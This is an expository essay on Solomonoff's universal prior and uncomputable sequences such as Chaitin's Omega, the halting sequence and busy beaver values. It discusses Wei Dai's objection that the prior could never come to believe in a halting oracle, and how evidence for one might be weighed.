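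A gambler who starts with one dollar and bets on each digit at even odds, dividing their money in the proportions that M gives, has about M(x) · 2^n dollars after the n digits of x. *Aspects of Chaitin's Omega* (Barmpalias, 2017) describes incompressible sequences equivalently as those on which no effective betting strategy wins without limit. M's strategy counts as effective in this sense because M is lower semicomputable. The gambler's money on Omega's digits therefore never exceeds some fixed amount, so M's loss is at most a constant number of bits lower than a fair coin's. By dominance, it is also at most a constant higher. For a million digits of Omega, M's loss is a million bits, give or take a constant.

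Computable predictors do no better. Each has positive weight in the mixture M, so if one's advantage over fair-coin guessing, measured in bits, grew without bound, M's would too.

M does much better when two devices print the same digits. Suppose they take turns, so that the data consist of Omega's first digit twice, then its second digit twice, and so on. One component of the mixture gives each possible value of the first device's digit probability 1/2 and predicts that the second device will repeat it, so it loses one bit per pair. M therefore loses at most n + c bits on n pairs, while assigning probability 1/2 to every digit would lose 2n.

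This bound covers only the total, but M does predict the second device's digits in particular. The argument uses every string in which the two devices agree on some number of digits and then disagree on the next one, where the string ends. None of these strings is the beginning of another, so M's values for them add up to at most 1. There are 2^i such strings with the disagreement at the i-th digit, one for each possible sequence of i digits from the first device. In exactly one of them, the first device prints Omega's digits. If we multiply M's value for that string by 2^i and add up the results for all i, the sum must be finite. Otherwise a program could detect a difference between Omega and typical coin tosses, which Omega's randomness rules out.

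Just before the second device prints its i-th digit, M's value for the actual data is at least a constant times 2^(−i). Dividing by this value shows that the probabilities M assigns to wrong digits from the second device have a finite sum. These probabilities therefore go to zero, and M predicts only finitely many of the second device's digits incorrectly. So M comes to predict the second device from the first, although both are uncomputable and M never predicts the first.

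The two devices needn't print the same thing, because Omega's digits also encode halting answers. Suppose one device prints twenty digits of Omega, and then a halting oracle prints whether each of the 2,097,150 programs of one to twenty bits halts. Some program copies twenty coin tosses to its output, treats them as Omega's digits, and computes the two million answers from them. M's total loss is therefore at most 20 bits for the digits, about 9 bits to specify how many digits there are, and a constant, with nothing added for the answers.

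If the coin tosses give a number larger than Omega, that program stalls, waiting forever for a total that is never reached. Any component that derives all the oracle's answers from Omega's digits must be able to stall, as the semimeasures in M can. This is because Omega is not "truth-table complete", as Calude and Nies prove in *Chaitin Ω Numbers and Strong Reducibilities*. That is, no method can answer every halting question correctly if it fixes in advance which digits of Omega to read and gives some answer whatever those digits turn out to be.

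### Fixed and adaptive questions

A halting oracle can also supply the digits of Omega, if we choose the questions well. For any fraction r, we can write a program that adds up the probabilities of halting programs as it finds them and stops when the total exceeds r. This program halts exactly when Omega is larger than r, so the oracle can determine whether Omega is larger than r.

The first question uses r = 1/2. If the answer is yes, Omega's first binary digit is 1, and the next question uses r = 3/4. If the answer is no, the first digit is 0, and the next question uses r = 1/4. Each further answer halves the remaining interval and gives one more digit. If we write yes as 1 and no as 0, the oracle's answers are the digits of Omega, so M predicts them no better than a fair coin, apart from a constant.

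The counting method fails here because it needs the whole list of questions at the start, and in this search the second question depends on the first answer.

With a fixed list, we would have to ask about every fraction that the search might reach. Tadaki (2009), in *Chaitin Ω numbers and halting problems*, uses this method in one of his proofs, finding the digits by asking about every possible string of the right length. To get twenty digits, we need to ask about the fractions 1/2^20, 2/2^20 and so on, which makes 1,048,575 questions. In that order, the answers are yes for every fraction below Omega and no for the rest, so the only information in them is the place where yes changes to no, which takes 20 bits to specify. M therefore loses about twenty bits on these answers, as it does on the answers to the twenty adaptive questions, which give the same digits.

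Between these extremes, experimenters might ask their questions in batches, using the answers to one batch to choose the next. If a batch has q questions, the number of yes answers has q + 1 possible values, and a program given this number can recover every answer by waiting until that many of the programs asked about have halted. Each batch therefore adds at most about log₂(q + 1) bits to M's loss, if the experimenters choose their questions by a computable rule. The next table applies this to 1,023 questions, leaving out the constant and the few bits needed to describe the arrangement.

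| Number of batches | Questions per batch | M's loss, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,023 | 10 bits |
| 33 | 31 | 165 bits |
| 341 | 3 | 682 bits |
| 1,023 | 1 | 1,023 bits |

A search for Omega reaches all of these limits. With 31 questions per batch, for example, the experimenters can divide the remaining interval into 32 equal parts and learn five binary digits at a time.

The same reasoning shows that M's loss on the first n answers of the halting sequence can't be much lower than log₂ n bits. Barmpalias reports Tadaki's result that about 2^(k + 2 log₂ k) answers from a halting list, in order of program length, are enough to calculate the first k digits of Omega. If M's loss on those answers were far below k bits, the digits would have a description far shorter than k bits, which is impossible. So M's loss on n answers from such a list is log₂ n, up to terms of order log₂ log₂ n.

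### The busy beaver sequence

M's loss per symbol is far lower on the busy beaver sequence than on the halting sequence. The k-th block of the busy beaver sequence is BB(k) ones followed by a zero.

We can bound the loss after k blocks by counting Turing machines. The table of a machine with k states and two symbols has 2k entries. Each entry specifies which symbol to write, whether to move left or right, and which of the k states to enter next or whether to halt. That gives 4(k + 1) options per entry and (4k + 4)^(2k) tables in all. A program that contains k and the number of these machines that halt can run all of them until that many have stopped. The last one to stop takes BB(k) steps. No smaller machine halts later than that, so the program can find BB(1) through BB(k − 1) by running the smaller machines for BB(k) steps. M's loss on the first k blocks is therefore at most 2k log₂(4k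 + 4) bits, plus a constant and the few bits needed to specify k.

| k | BB(k) | Machine tables | Bits for the number that halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 64 | 6 |
| 2 | 6 | 20,736 | 15 |
| 3 | 21 | 16,777,216 | 24 |
| 4 | 107 | about 2.6 × 10^10 | 35 |
| 5 | 47,176,870 | about 6.3 × 10^13 | 46 |
| 6 | unknown | about 2.3 × 10^17 | 58 |

*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) proves the fifth value using the Coq proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof. The first five blocks together have 47,177,010 symbols. A predictor that gives each symbol probability 1/2 would lose one bit per symbol, while M loses at most 46 bits in total, plus the small extra terms.

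For k = 5, M needs fewer than 46 bits. Many of the tables differ only in the names of their states or in entries that the machine never uses, so Blanchard and colleagues had to enumerate only 181,385,789 machines, and a number of that size takes 28 bits. Writing out 47,176,870 in binary takes just 26. Counting machines becomes essential at k = 6, where nobody could write out the value.

The best lower bound on BB(6) appears in bbchallenge's *BB(6)*, a page kept by the online collaboration that settled BB(5). A contributor known as mxdys found it in June 2025:

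BB(6) > 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8.10.

Here 10↑↑m is a tower of m tens, each one the exponent of the ten below it. The first tower is slightly taller than eight tens. Its value is the height of a second tower, whose value is the height of a third. The previous record, set earlier the same month, was a single tower of about 11 million tens. Even the 2022 record, a tower of about 15 tens, has more decimal digits than the universe has atoms, according to Quanta Magazine (2025).

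M's loss on all six blocks is still at most 58 bits, plus the small extra terms. This also limits its loss on the zero that ends the sixth block. Even after the long run of ones in that block, M gives the zero a probability of at least 2^(−58), reduced by a constant factor. Laplace's rule, which estimates the chance of a zero from the share of zeros so far, would give it a probability of less than 6/BB(6), and its loss on that one symbol would be too large to write out.

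M's loss on the busy beaver sequence grows without limit, but more slowly than any computable, nondecreasing, unbounded function of the length, such as the logarithm of the logarithm of the length. Let g be such a function, and let b(k) be the bound on M's loss after k blocks. For each k, a program can find the first length f(k) at which g exceeds b(k + 1). Since f is computable, BB(k) is larger than f(k) from some k onwards. By the end of block k the data are longer than BB(k), so g already exceeds b(k + 1), while M's loss is at most b(k + 1) until the end of the next block. The loss therefore stays below g throughout that block and every later one.

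This result covers predictions of the next symbol. Wei Dai based one of his objections to M on a different problem, betting on whether another zero will *ever* appear.

Nobody knows how many six-state machines halt, so nobody can use that count to match M's low loss. As of 30 October 2026, bbchallenge still listed 1,303 undecided machines, or 608 if equivalent machines count as one. One of them, Antihydra, halts only if a certain sequence of numbers behaves in a particular way, and determining whether it does resembles the unsolved Collatz problem.

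## Why is the exclusion called a flaw, and could evidence ever support an oracle?

A reasoner who uses the universal prior M may predict a halting oracle's answers well yet never believe that the device is an oracle. Wei Dai calls this a flaw in the prior, because enough evidence could persuade a person. He assumes that an oracle is not certainly impossible and that observations could be evidence for one. Other writers dispute both assumptions.

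### The aliens' box

In *is induction unformalizable?* (2005), Wei Dai imagines that aliens contact Earth and report that some laws of physics are uncomputable. They offer to sell black boxes that solve the halting problem, answering one question an hour, and provide a free sample. Scientists run every test they can think of and find no evidence that the sample isn't an oracle. But the AI that protects Earth from interstellar fraud uses a form of the universal prior, so it gives halting oracles probability zero. It forbids the sale and declares that the sample has answered every question correctly by chance.

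The logician Martin Davis had already asked in 1958 how we could rule out extraterrestrial visitors one day bringing us such a device. Dai uses this idea to argue that the prior M doesn't fully capture our intuitive notion of induction, because some observations could persuade us that uncomputable phenomena exist. In a later post, *Metaphilosophical Mysteries*, he adds that an agent with this prior could never realise that the prior is wrong, although people have come to suspect it.

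If the scientists work through a fixed list of programs, an AI that used M would not put the box's success down to pure chance. M's total log loss on the first million answers is then at most 29 bits plus a constant c, while the loss of a coin-toss hypothesis is a million bits. After a million correct answers, the coin-toss hypothesis has a share of at most 2^(c − 999,971) of M's remaining probability. The counting programs described earlier have a far lower loss. The AI would expect the box's next answer to be right and would attribute its success to a computable mechanism with a finite stock of built-in information.

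The verdict is nearly correct if the scientists choose each question based on earlier answers, so that the answers give the digits of Chaitin's Omega. M predicts those digits no better than chance. Dai's story therefore describes M's predictions accurately only for some ways of questioning the box, but his complaint about belief applies to all of them.

### A constant of nature

The halting sequence could also turn up in the laws of physics. In *Computability and Physical Theories*, an essay from 1986, Geroch and Hartle (2018) consider a theory that predicts a particular number as the result of an experiment. In base 3, the number's n-th digit is 1 if the n-th program on a list halts and 0 if it doesn't. To test the theory, physicists would measure the number to some accuracy and compare the result with the prediction. No algorithm can compute the prediction to every accuracy. Geroch and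 Hartle point out that the theory is still testable, but each new level of accuracy will require new ideas about how to work out the prediction.

Some measured numbers would be irrelevant. For example, anyone could cut two metal rods so that the ratio of their lengths encoded some halting answers, but this would reveal nothing about physics. Geroch and Hartle therefore call a number measurable only if a technician could obtain it to any accuracy by following finite instructions, starting from unprepared raw materials. The proton-to-electron mass ratio qualifies, but the Earth-to-Moon mass ratio does not.

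In a version posted online in April 2011, physicists have found a theory of everything with one open parameter, such as the fine structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism. They measure many of the parameter's binary digits, and someone notices that the n-th digit seems to be 1 exactly when the n-th Turing machine halts on a blank tape. The match needn't cover consecutive digits, because nobody could confirm some of the zeros. The rule behind the digits would be short and natural, but a reasoner using M could never raise the rule's probability above zero.

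### The argument in premises

Both cases rely on an argument with three premises:

1. It is not certain that the world is computable.
2. A rational prior gives probability zero only to what is certainly impossible.
3. M gives probability zero to an uncomputable world.

If all three are true, M is not a rational prior.

The third premise is too broad, since M gives positive probability to the set of all uncomputable sequences. But M does give probability zero to the oracle hypothesis (H), the claim that the box will answer correctly for every program on a complete list. The argument then needs only the premise that H is not certainly false.

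### Could physics allow an oracle?

Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, hold that the computable measures include essentially any conceivable natural environment. They appeal to the Church-Turing thesis and add that every physical system we know of is computable. But the original thesis covers only human calculation, so it doesn't support a claim about nature. The second point is better evidence, though we might still discover a physical system that isn't computable.

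Özkural (2015), in *Ultimate Intelligence Part I*, makes a stronger claim, that physics has in effect proved M's convergence theorem applicable everywhere. He gives three main arguments:

- A finite list of numbers describes the quantum state of any finite system.
- A quantum computer can simulate any local quantum system, and an ordinary computer can simulate a quantum computer.
- The Bekenstein bound, a result from the physics of black holes, limits the entropy of any region with finite size and energy.

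A hypercomputer would need infinite memory or infinite speed, Özkural argues, and therefore infinite entropy and energy.

These arguments don't establish that an oracle is impossible. A finite list of numbers can include an uncomputable one. For example, a coin that lands heads with probability Omega has only two outcomes, but their probabilities are uncomputable. The limit on memory also excludes too much, since a universal Turing machine needs an unlimited tape. If we set that limit aside for Turing machines, we need a separate reason to apply it to oracles. Even a good argument from current physics makes H improbable rather than certainly false, because we accept the laws of physics on evidence, and Dai's aliens claim to have evidence that we got some of them wrong.

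Several people have taken uncomputable physics seriously. *Strong Determinism vs. Computability* (Calude, Campbell and colleagues, 1994) quotes Roger Penrose's suggestion that physics needs a radical new theory, which will turn out to be "of an essentially non-computational character", and gives its own examples of uncomputable physical laws. The philosophers Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot, who coined the word "hypercomputation", think it is an open question whether a physical hypercomputer is possible, according to the forum post *Can somebody explain this to me?*, whose author is more doubtful.

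Geroch and Hartle's candidate is quantum gravity. In one approach, its predictions are averages over all possible four-dimensional shapes of the universe. To calculate such an average, a computer would list shapes made from simple building blocks and remove the duplicates. But no program can tell, for every pair of these shapes, whether they are topologically the same.

This doesn't prove that the predictions are uncomputable, because another method might avoid the problem. Geroch and Hartle illustrate this with a sum that has a term for each halting program n, equal to 3^(−n) divided by the number of steps the program takes. We can compute this sum without knowing which programs halt, because a program that is still running after 1,000 steps can add less than a thousandth of 3^(−n), so we can ignore it unless we need more accuracy.

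Other proposals use Malament-Hogarth spacetimes, which are solutions to the equations of general relativity. In such a spacetime, a computer can run forever by its own clock, and its entire run can still lie in the past of an observer whose clock has advanced by a finite amount. The computer runs a program and sends a signal if the program halts. If no signal has reached the observer by the end of that finite time, the program never halts. Gábor Etesi and István Németi have discussed how this might work near a black hole. *Definability as Hypercomputational Effect* quotes Davis's reply that, even if the theory describes our universe, it may be impossible to build a device that exploits it. For one thing, the computer would have to keep working forever.

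*Practical Intractability* (2012) calls Davis's critique of hypercomputation the best known. In *Why there is no such discipline as hypercomputation*, Davis argues that people would already need something uncomputable to program a hypercomputer. This is a serious problem for a device that stores uncomputable information in a dial setting, but less so for one that gets its power from the structure of spacetime. So there are good reasons to think an oracle very unlikely, but none of them justifies certainty that oracles are impossible, and the first premise requires only that this certainty be unjustified.

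### Must a rational prior leave room for it?

Rathmanner and Hutter themselves endorse a version of the second premise. They follow the Greek philosopher Epicurus, who advised keeping every explanation that fits the observations, and infer that every environment must have a prior probability above zero. But they apply this only to computable environments and acknowledge that the others get zero.

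They also criticise an older method for the same kind of exclusion. If we treat every proportion of black ravens between 0 and 1 as equally likely, each exact proportion has probability zero, including 1, so no number of black ravens can support the claim that all ravens are black. M avoids this problem for computable patterns, but Dai objects that it remains for the halting sequence.

The second premise is too strong in its original form, because no prior can satisfy it. At most n infinite sequences can each have a probability of 1/n or more, so a prior can give positive probability to only countably many sequences. Since there are uncountably many, every prior gives zero to some sequences that might occur.

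A weaker principle is enough for Dai's purpose: a prior should not give zero to a hypothesis that people can state precisely and take seriously. H meets this condition, since we can define an oracle in a sentence. The principle also explains why a zero matters here but is harmless for an individual infinite sequence of coin tosses. We have no reason in advance to want to become convinced of a particular sequence, but we would have such a reason for H if a box kept giving correct halting answers. Dai doubts that any prior can fully satisfy the weaker principle, since a prior based on a stronger kind of machine would exclude devices that are stronger still.

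A commenter on *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, a forum post, argues instead that if an oracle were physically possible, we should redefine "computable" to include whatever it outputs. But M is defined in terms of Turing machines, so redefining the word would not change M. We would also need to believe in the oracle before we had a reason to change the definition, and reasoning with M can't lead us to that belief.

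### What can a test establish?

We can check some of the box's answers by running the program in question, but only in two of the four possible cases.

| The box's answer | If it is right | If it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "Halts" | The program eventually stops, which confirms it | We may wait forever without finding out |
| "Never halts" | We may wait forever without finding out | The program eventually stops, which refutes it |

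Mathematical proof lets us test a supposed halting oracle on programs we can't run to the end. We know from a proof that the six-state Turing machine behind the current record for BB(6) halts, but only after more steps than any computer could run. A box that only simulated programs for up to 10^100 steps would get this machine wrong. We can also prove that some programs never halt, such as one that repeats the same loop.

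Even so, these tests can't distinguish an oracle from a very good computer. Hal Finney (2005), in *Re: is induction unformalizable?*, replied to Dai that the box might contain a fast algorithm for every problem in the class NP, roughly the problems whose solutions are easy to check. Most computer scientists doubt that such an algorithm exists, but nobody has ruled it out. Success on a problem we have already solved may only mean that the box has more computing power than we do. If we can't solve a problem but can check the box's answer, the fast algorithm could have solved it too. Finney finds such an algorithm far easier to accept than a true oracle.

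Finney wondered whether harder tests exist, and mentioned finding the shortest route through a set of cities, because nobody knows a quick way to check that a route is the shortest. This isn't a harder test, since a fast NP solver could find the shortest route by repeatedly checking whether a route below a certain length exists. His main point also covers proofs, since a fast NP solver could find any proof short enough for us to check.

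Suppose we start with weights of 1 for the hypothesis that the box is guessing, 2^(−20) for a fast solver and 2^(−50) for a true oracle. The box then correctly answers 60 questions whose answers we can check. A guesser would do this with probability 2^(−60), while a solver or an oracle would be certain to, so the weights become 2^(−60), 2^(−20) and 2^(−50). The oracle is now about a thousand times more probable than guessing, but it is still about a billion times less probable than the solver, and more questions of this kind will never change that ratio.

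Ben Goertzel (2005), in *RE: is induction unformalizable?*, argues more generally that no evidence a finite mind can understand distinguishes "uncomputable" from "uncomputable within the resources I have", so such a mind should give both the same probability. This doesn't follow, because if no evidence distinguishes two hypotheses, the ratio of their probabilities keeps its prior value, which need not be 1. Anything uncomputable is also uncomputable within my resources, but the reverse is false, so the second hypothesis should usually be more probable. Goertzel's rule would also count against M, since M gives the two hypotheses different probabilities.

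Davis similarly objects that no finite amount of data can distinguish a computable sequence from an uncomputable one. This is true, because for any finite string there is a program that prints it. But this doesn't make oracles a special case, since ordinary claims about machines have the same problem. No finite set of sums can show that a calculator would add every pair of numbers correctly. We believe it would because the alternatives are more complicated or fit badly with what we know of its design. Timothy Chow (2004), in *The Myth of Hypercomputation*, largely agrees with Davis but notes that even counting the marbles in a jar relies on assumptions about physics.

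Testing may eventually favour the oracle over simpler alternatives. One rival hypothesis is that the box answers "halts" exactly when a program halts within T steps, for some enormous number T. This fits any finite set of tests if T exceeds the running time of every halting program tested. But anyone who knew such a T could work out all the answers, so for the first n programs on a list, describing T takes at least about log₂ n bits. The description of H stays the same length, so with enough tests the rival hypothesis becomes the more complicated one.

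Evidence could also come from a theory that made many successful computable predictions and implied that a certain device solves the halting problem. We would then have a reason to trust the device that didn't depend on checking each answer. Dai's story excludes this kind of evidence because the aliens don't let anyone look inside the box.

### Theories with uncomputable predictions

Those comparisons depend on prior probabilities. Kelly and Schulte (1995) avoid this dependence in *The Computable Testability of Theories Making Uncomputable Predictions*. They ask whether a program can reach the truth, however the data turn out, about a theory whose predictions no program can derive.

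For the halting sequence, their answer is a partial yes. A program can *refute* H in the limit, meaning that it eventually rejects H for good if H is false, and never does so if H is true. One way is to track the first answer on the list that currently looks wrong. A "halts" answer looks wrong until the program it describes stops, and a "never halts" answer looks right until then. At each step, the refuting program rejects H if the first suspicious answer is the same as at the previous step, and withdraws any rejection if that answer has changed or there is none. If the box has made a mistake, the first suspicious answer eventually stays the same, so the rejection becomes permanent. If the box is an oracle, each suspicion eventually clears up, so every rejection is withdrawn.

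No program can *verify* H in the limit, by eventually accepting it for good exactly when it is true. Suppose one could. On the true answers, it would accept H at every stage after some stage s. On any other infinite sequence of answers, it would fail to accept H at some stage after s. A second program with s built in could then extend every possible string of answers in parallel and discard each string on which the first program failed to accept H after stage s. Since each question has only two possible answers, the surviving strings would eventually all have the same next answer. The second program could therefore print the halting sequence, which is impossible.

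Yes-or-no answers cause part of the difficulty. Suppose we instead ask the box how many steps each program takes to halt, with 0 for a program that never does. If the box answers 5,000, we run the program for 5,000 steps and check that it stops exactly then. If the box answers 0, we keep running the program and reject the box if it ever stops. We can now detect any wrong answer in finite time. A program can therefore refute with certainty the hypothesis that the box always answers correctly, which means the program permanently rejects the hypothesis if it is false and never rejects it if it is true.

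Kelly and Schulte prove that a theory's predictions must be computable if the theory predicts every observation exactly, each observation has finitely many possible values, and a program can refute the theory with certainty. The result does not hold when an observation has infinitely many possible values, as a number of steps does. For that case, they construct a theory that a program can refute with certainty, although its predictions cannot be computed by a machine with a halting oracle, by a machine with an oracle for the halting problem of those machines, or by a machine at any later finite level of this sequence.

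Kelly and Schulte regard this as a problem for Bayesian methods. A Bayesian who conditions on the data must give a theory probability zero as soon as the data contradict it. The program that refutes the box's claims about running times, by contrast, may need to wait a very long time before it finds that an earlier answer of 0 was wrong. For the theory they construct, they prove that no Bayesian method at any of those finite levels can approach the truth on every possible data stream. They add, however, that each such method succeeds with probability 1 according to its own prior. They leave open whether requiring success on every data stream is too strict, or whether requiring it only with probability 1 is too lenient.

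### How fast could belief in an oracle grow?

Suppose we give H a prior probability of 2^(−50), roughly what it would get if its description took 50 bits, and give the rest to M. H assigns probability 1 to every correct answer. After a series of correct answers, the odds of H against M are therefore 2^(L − 50) to 1, where L is M's log loss on those answers in bits. The odds become even when L reaches 50.

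How long this takes depends on how the scientists choose their questions. The next table uses the earlier bounds on M's loss over n answers, without the constants. These bounds are log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n bits for a fixed list of questions and n bits for the digits of Omega.

| Correct answers | Odds of H, fixed list (at most) | Odds of H, digits of Omega |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2^(−39) to 1 | 1 to 1 |
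| 1,024 | 2^(−33) to 1 | 2^974 to 1 |
| 2^20, about a million | 2^(−21) to 1 | 2^1,048,526 to 1 |
| 2^40, about a trillion | 1.6 to 1 | beyond 2^(10^12) to 1 |

With a fixed list, the odds grow only about as fast as the number of answers, and they can't become even before about 700 billion answers. At the aliens' rate of one question an hour, that would take more than 80 million years. Each bit in c roughly halves both figures. With the cruder bound of about 2 log₂ n bits, the odds would seem to grow as n², and 2^25 answers, or about 34 million, would seem enough.

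With adaptive questions, about 50 answers plus a constant are enough. If the constant were small, the scientists would finish in just over two days.

The physical constant provides much weaker evidence, because its digits follow a fixed list. Ten decimal digits are equivalent to about 33 bits. If these all matched the halting sequence, the odds of H would rise by a factor of at most about a thousand, ignoring c. If they matched the digits of Omega instead, the factor would be about 2^33, or nine billion.

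### Why no program can make this update

The table assumes that the agent knows whether each answer is correct. After 50 answers that give digits of Omega, H has a probability of about one half if every digit is right and zero if any digit is wrong. An observer who can't work out Omega's digits independently can't tell these two cases apart. The answers to the questions that would distinguish an oracle from M fastest are therefore hard to check.

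This difficulty would remain for a computer of any size. Suppose a program could calculate the probability of H after any series of answers, to any desired precision. If every answer so far has been right, H keeps a positive probability if the answer for the next program on the list is correct, and drops to zero probability if it is wrong. We could calculate the probability of H for both possible answers, more and more precisely, until one was clearly above zero, and that answer would be the correct one. Repeating this step would solve the halting problem for the whole list, which no program can do, so no program can calculate the probability of H in this way.

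Kelly and Schulte prove a general version of this result. Suppose a theory predicts every observation exactly. If a program gives the theory probability zero whenever the data contradict it, but doesn't settle on zero when the theory is true, then the theory's predictions must be computable. A computable agent that wants to avoid settling on zero for H if H is true must therefore sometimes give H a positive probability after the box has made a mistake.

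The ideal update is no less computable than M's own predictions, since both are limit-computable. A program can approximate the probability of H by assuming that any program still running will never halt, and revising its estimate whenever one does.

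## Can a computable reasoner who believes in oracles do better?

A person who believes in a halting oracle can't beat the universal prior M on log loss by more than a constant, as long as a program could carry out the person's reasoning. If we instead count correct guesses or the payoffs from certain bets, the person can sometimes beat M by an arbitrarily large margin. In some of these games, every other method would fail too.

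### Methods of prediction instead of possible worlds

In his complaint, Wei Dai treats each hypothesis in the mixture as a description of a world, so using M seems to require assuming that the world is computable. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, rejected this reading in a reply to Dai (2009) in *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*. In his view, using M requires no assumptions about the universe, and M is meant to do at least as well as any computable probability distribution a person could put over the universe, including those of people who think the universe is uncomputable.

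The mathematician described earlier is convinced that a box is an oracle and gives odds for each of its answers. If a program could compute those odds, her probabilities form a computable measure, and the mixture includes it whatever she believes about the box. By dominance, M's total loss exceeds hers by at most the length of that program in bits, plus a constant. The argument requires only that she always produces a probability for the next symbol, and that her probabilities for 0 and 1 don't add up to more than 1.

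The bound depends, though, on the length of the program that simulates her. If that program were a trillion bits long, M could lose a trillion bits more than she does, and the bound would not be informative within anyone's lifetime. It is much more informative about methods that we can state briefly.

Dai at first agreed that a computable human couldn't beat M in a prediction game and that coming to believe in uncomputable physics wouldn't help. He then remembered one counterexample and constructed several others.

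### The orb

Suppose Alice uses Solomonoff induction and Bob is an ordinary human. Bob finds an orb in the solar system that emits decimal digits, and he says they are the digits of Chaitin's Omega. He has calculated the first two digits of Omega, and they match the orb's. Alice is only mildly surprised, because two digits would match by chance one time in a hundred, so the match provides about 6.6 bits of evidence.

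Bob has no way to calculate the orb's next digit, although he says he can now predict the orb better than Alice can. If he is right about the orb, its digits are incompressible, so in the long run he can do no better than giving each possible digit a probability of one in ten. Alice does equally well, up to a constant.

Bob then uses his belief that the digits are Omega's to work out which theorems are provable, and later sees mathematicians prove them. Alice can do this too, because the mixture includes programs that treat the digits as random when they predict the orb and as digits of Omega when they predict anything else. Whether such a program "believes" that the orb emits Omega is a matter of interpretation, since nothing in its code labels the digits as Omega's.

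Alice also wouldn't dismiss the orb's record as a coincidence for long. Suppose a program of this kind starts with a weight of 2^(−20), and the rest of the weight is on programs that treat each theorem as a coin toss. Every correct prediction doubles the program's relative weight. After 20 theorems the odds are even, and after 30 they are about a thousand to one in its favour.

Theorems are a poor test of the orb because another program in the mixture searches for the proofs without it. The orb saves Bob time, but M's definition puts no limit on computing time. Alice gains from the orb only when she predicts something that no program can work out unaided, such as the answers of a second oracle.

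### Will another zero ever appear?

Dai's 2008 counterexample uses the busy beaver sequence, in which each block of 1s ends in a single 0. In his 2009 version, the block lengths are BB(1), BB(2), BB(4), BB(8) and so on. After each symbol, the players state the probability that another 0 will ever appear. Dai argues that M's probability gets too low during a long run of 1s, while a mathematician who suspects a busy beaver sequence would keep hers above some fixed level.

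He is right about M. A program can reproduce the first k blocks and then print 1s forever, using only about 2 log₂ k extra bits to specify k. A program that prints another 0 as late as the real one must specify an enormous number, and the number of bits this takes grows much faster with k. Therefore, late in a long block, almost all of M's remaining weight is on programs that never print another 0. The next 0 eliminates them, and the same thing happens in the next block.

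The mathematician reacts differently to a long run of 1s. She stays confident that a 0 is coming and concludes that the block is longer than she expected. A computable probability distribution can do the same while still updating on the evidence. Let H give a block of m ones the probability 1/(m(m + 1)), for m = 1, 2, 3 and so on. These probabilities add up to 1, and the chance of a block with at least m ones is 1/m. After m ones, the probability under H that the next symbol is 0 is therefore 1/(m + 1). This goes to zero as the block gets longer, but the probability that a 0 will come *eventually* stays at 1.

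H is in the mixture, so M's total loss exceeds H's by at most a constant, however many times M wrongly becomes sure that the 0s are over. A smaller mixture shows how these errors can cost so little. Give H a weight of 1/2. Divide the other half among hypotheses G₁, G₂, G₃ and so on, where G_k follows H until the k-th 0 and then prints 1s for ever. Let the weight of G_k be 1/(2k(k + 1)). After k zeros and then m ones, the probability that another 0 will ever appear is

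k(k + 2) / (k(k + 2) + m).

The next table applies this to the ordinary busy beaver sequence.

| Block | Ones in the block | Probability of another 0, just before it comes | Extra loss over the block, compared with H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 0.33 | 0.42 bits |
| 3 | 21 | 0.28 | 0.17 bits |
| 4 | 107 | 0.12 | 0.09 bits |
| 5 | 47,176,870 | 0.0000005 | 0.06 bits |
| 6 | BB(6) | less than 35/BB(6) | 0.04 bits |

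In the fifth block, G₄ raises the mixture's probability for each 1, so the mixture gains 20.85 bits on H over the 47 million ones. It then loses 20.91 bits to H on the 0, for a net loss of 0.06 bits. Over all the blocks, the mixture never loses more than 1 bit to H, because H has half the weight.

H's certainty that a 0 will come doesn't help much in predicting when. H loses about 51 bits on the fifth block, and its loss on the sixth is too large to write out. M's total loss on all six blocks is at most 58 bits plus small terms. M predicts the individual symbols far better than H, even though it assigns a probability close to 0 to an event that H correctly assigns probability 1.

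So log loss on successive symbols does not measure beliefs about the whole future. Those beliefs could still matter if people bet on them. Just before the end of the fifth block, a $1 bet that another 0 will appear would return almost $2 million at the small mixture's odds.

### An adversary that knows the prediction

In another of Dai's games, each player makes a single guess per round. A being with a hypercomputer works out which bit M gives the higher probability and supplies the other, so M guesses wrong every time.

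A player who always guesses 0 is right whenever M guesses 1, which happens infinitely often. If M guessed 1 only finitely many times, it would guess 0 in every round from some point on, and every bit after that would be 1. The sequence would then be computable, so M would soon start to guess 1.

Yudkowsky replied that we should score the probabilities instead of the guesses. He expected M's probabilities to get so close to one half that M would lose only a finite amount to a fair coin. This follows from dominance, which limits M's total extra loss to some constant c. In each round, M gives the actual bit a probability of 1/2 − ε, where ε is zero or more and may vary between rounds. M's extra loss in that round is −log₂(1 − 2ε) bits, which is at least 2.88ε. The values of ε therefore add up to at most 0.35c over the infinite game, or 3.5 if c is 10 bits.

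The adversary's sequence also looks like coin tosses. M loses at least one bit per round on it. If either symbol made up clearly more than half of the sequence, Laplace's rule would lose less than one bit per round, and so would M. The player who always guesses 0 is therefore right about half the time in the long run. The sequence is as incompressible as Omega, because a gambler who bets in M's proportions never has more than the original dollar.

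*does solomonoff always win*, a forum discussion from 2011, covers this game at length. One participant replies that for *any* method that picks its guess from the past data, we can build a sequence that defeats it, so the game is no reason to prefer a rival to M. Another answers that real life can be unfair too, and that we can't always refuse to choose. The game does show that a method can assign good probabilities and still guess badly.

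Random guessing removes most of the problem. Suppose someone using M guesses each bit at random, with the probabilities M assigns, and the adversary knows those probabilities but can't foresee the guesses. The expected number of correct guesses in n rounds is then at least n/2 − 0.35c.

### Lucky guessers

In the same discussion, Paul Christiano suggested that a randomised method could do as well as the best computable strategy, to within a constant, in any game with bounded payoffs. Participants in a related thread cited a proof on the mathematics question site MathOverflow that a lucky human can beat any prior. For games that count correct guesses, the two claims can't both be true if "constant" means a fixed number of points.

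The lucky human wins this dispute. *A math problem I'm trying to figure out now* is about whether any strategy in a certain class can stay within a constant of all the others. A reader proposes a test with two simple players, one that always guesses 0 and one that always guesses 1. The reader only sketches an argument about random walks, but a short calculation with averages completes it.

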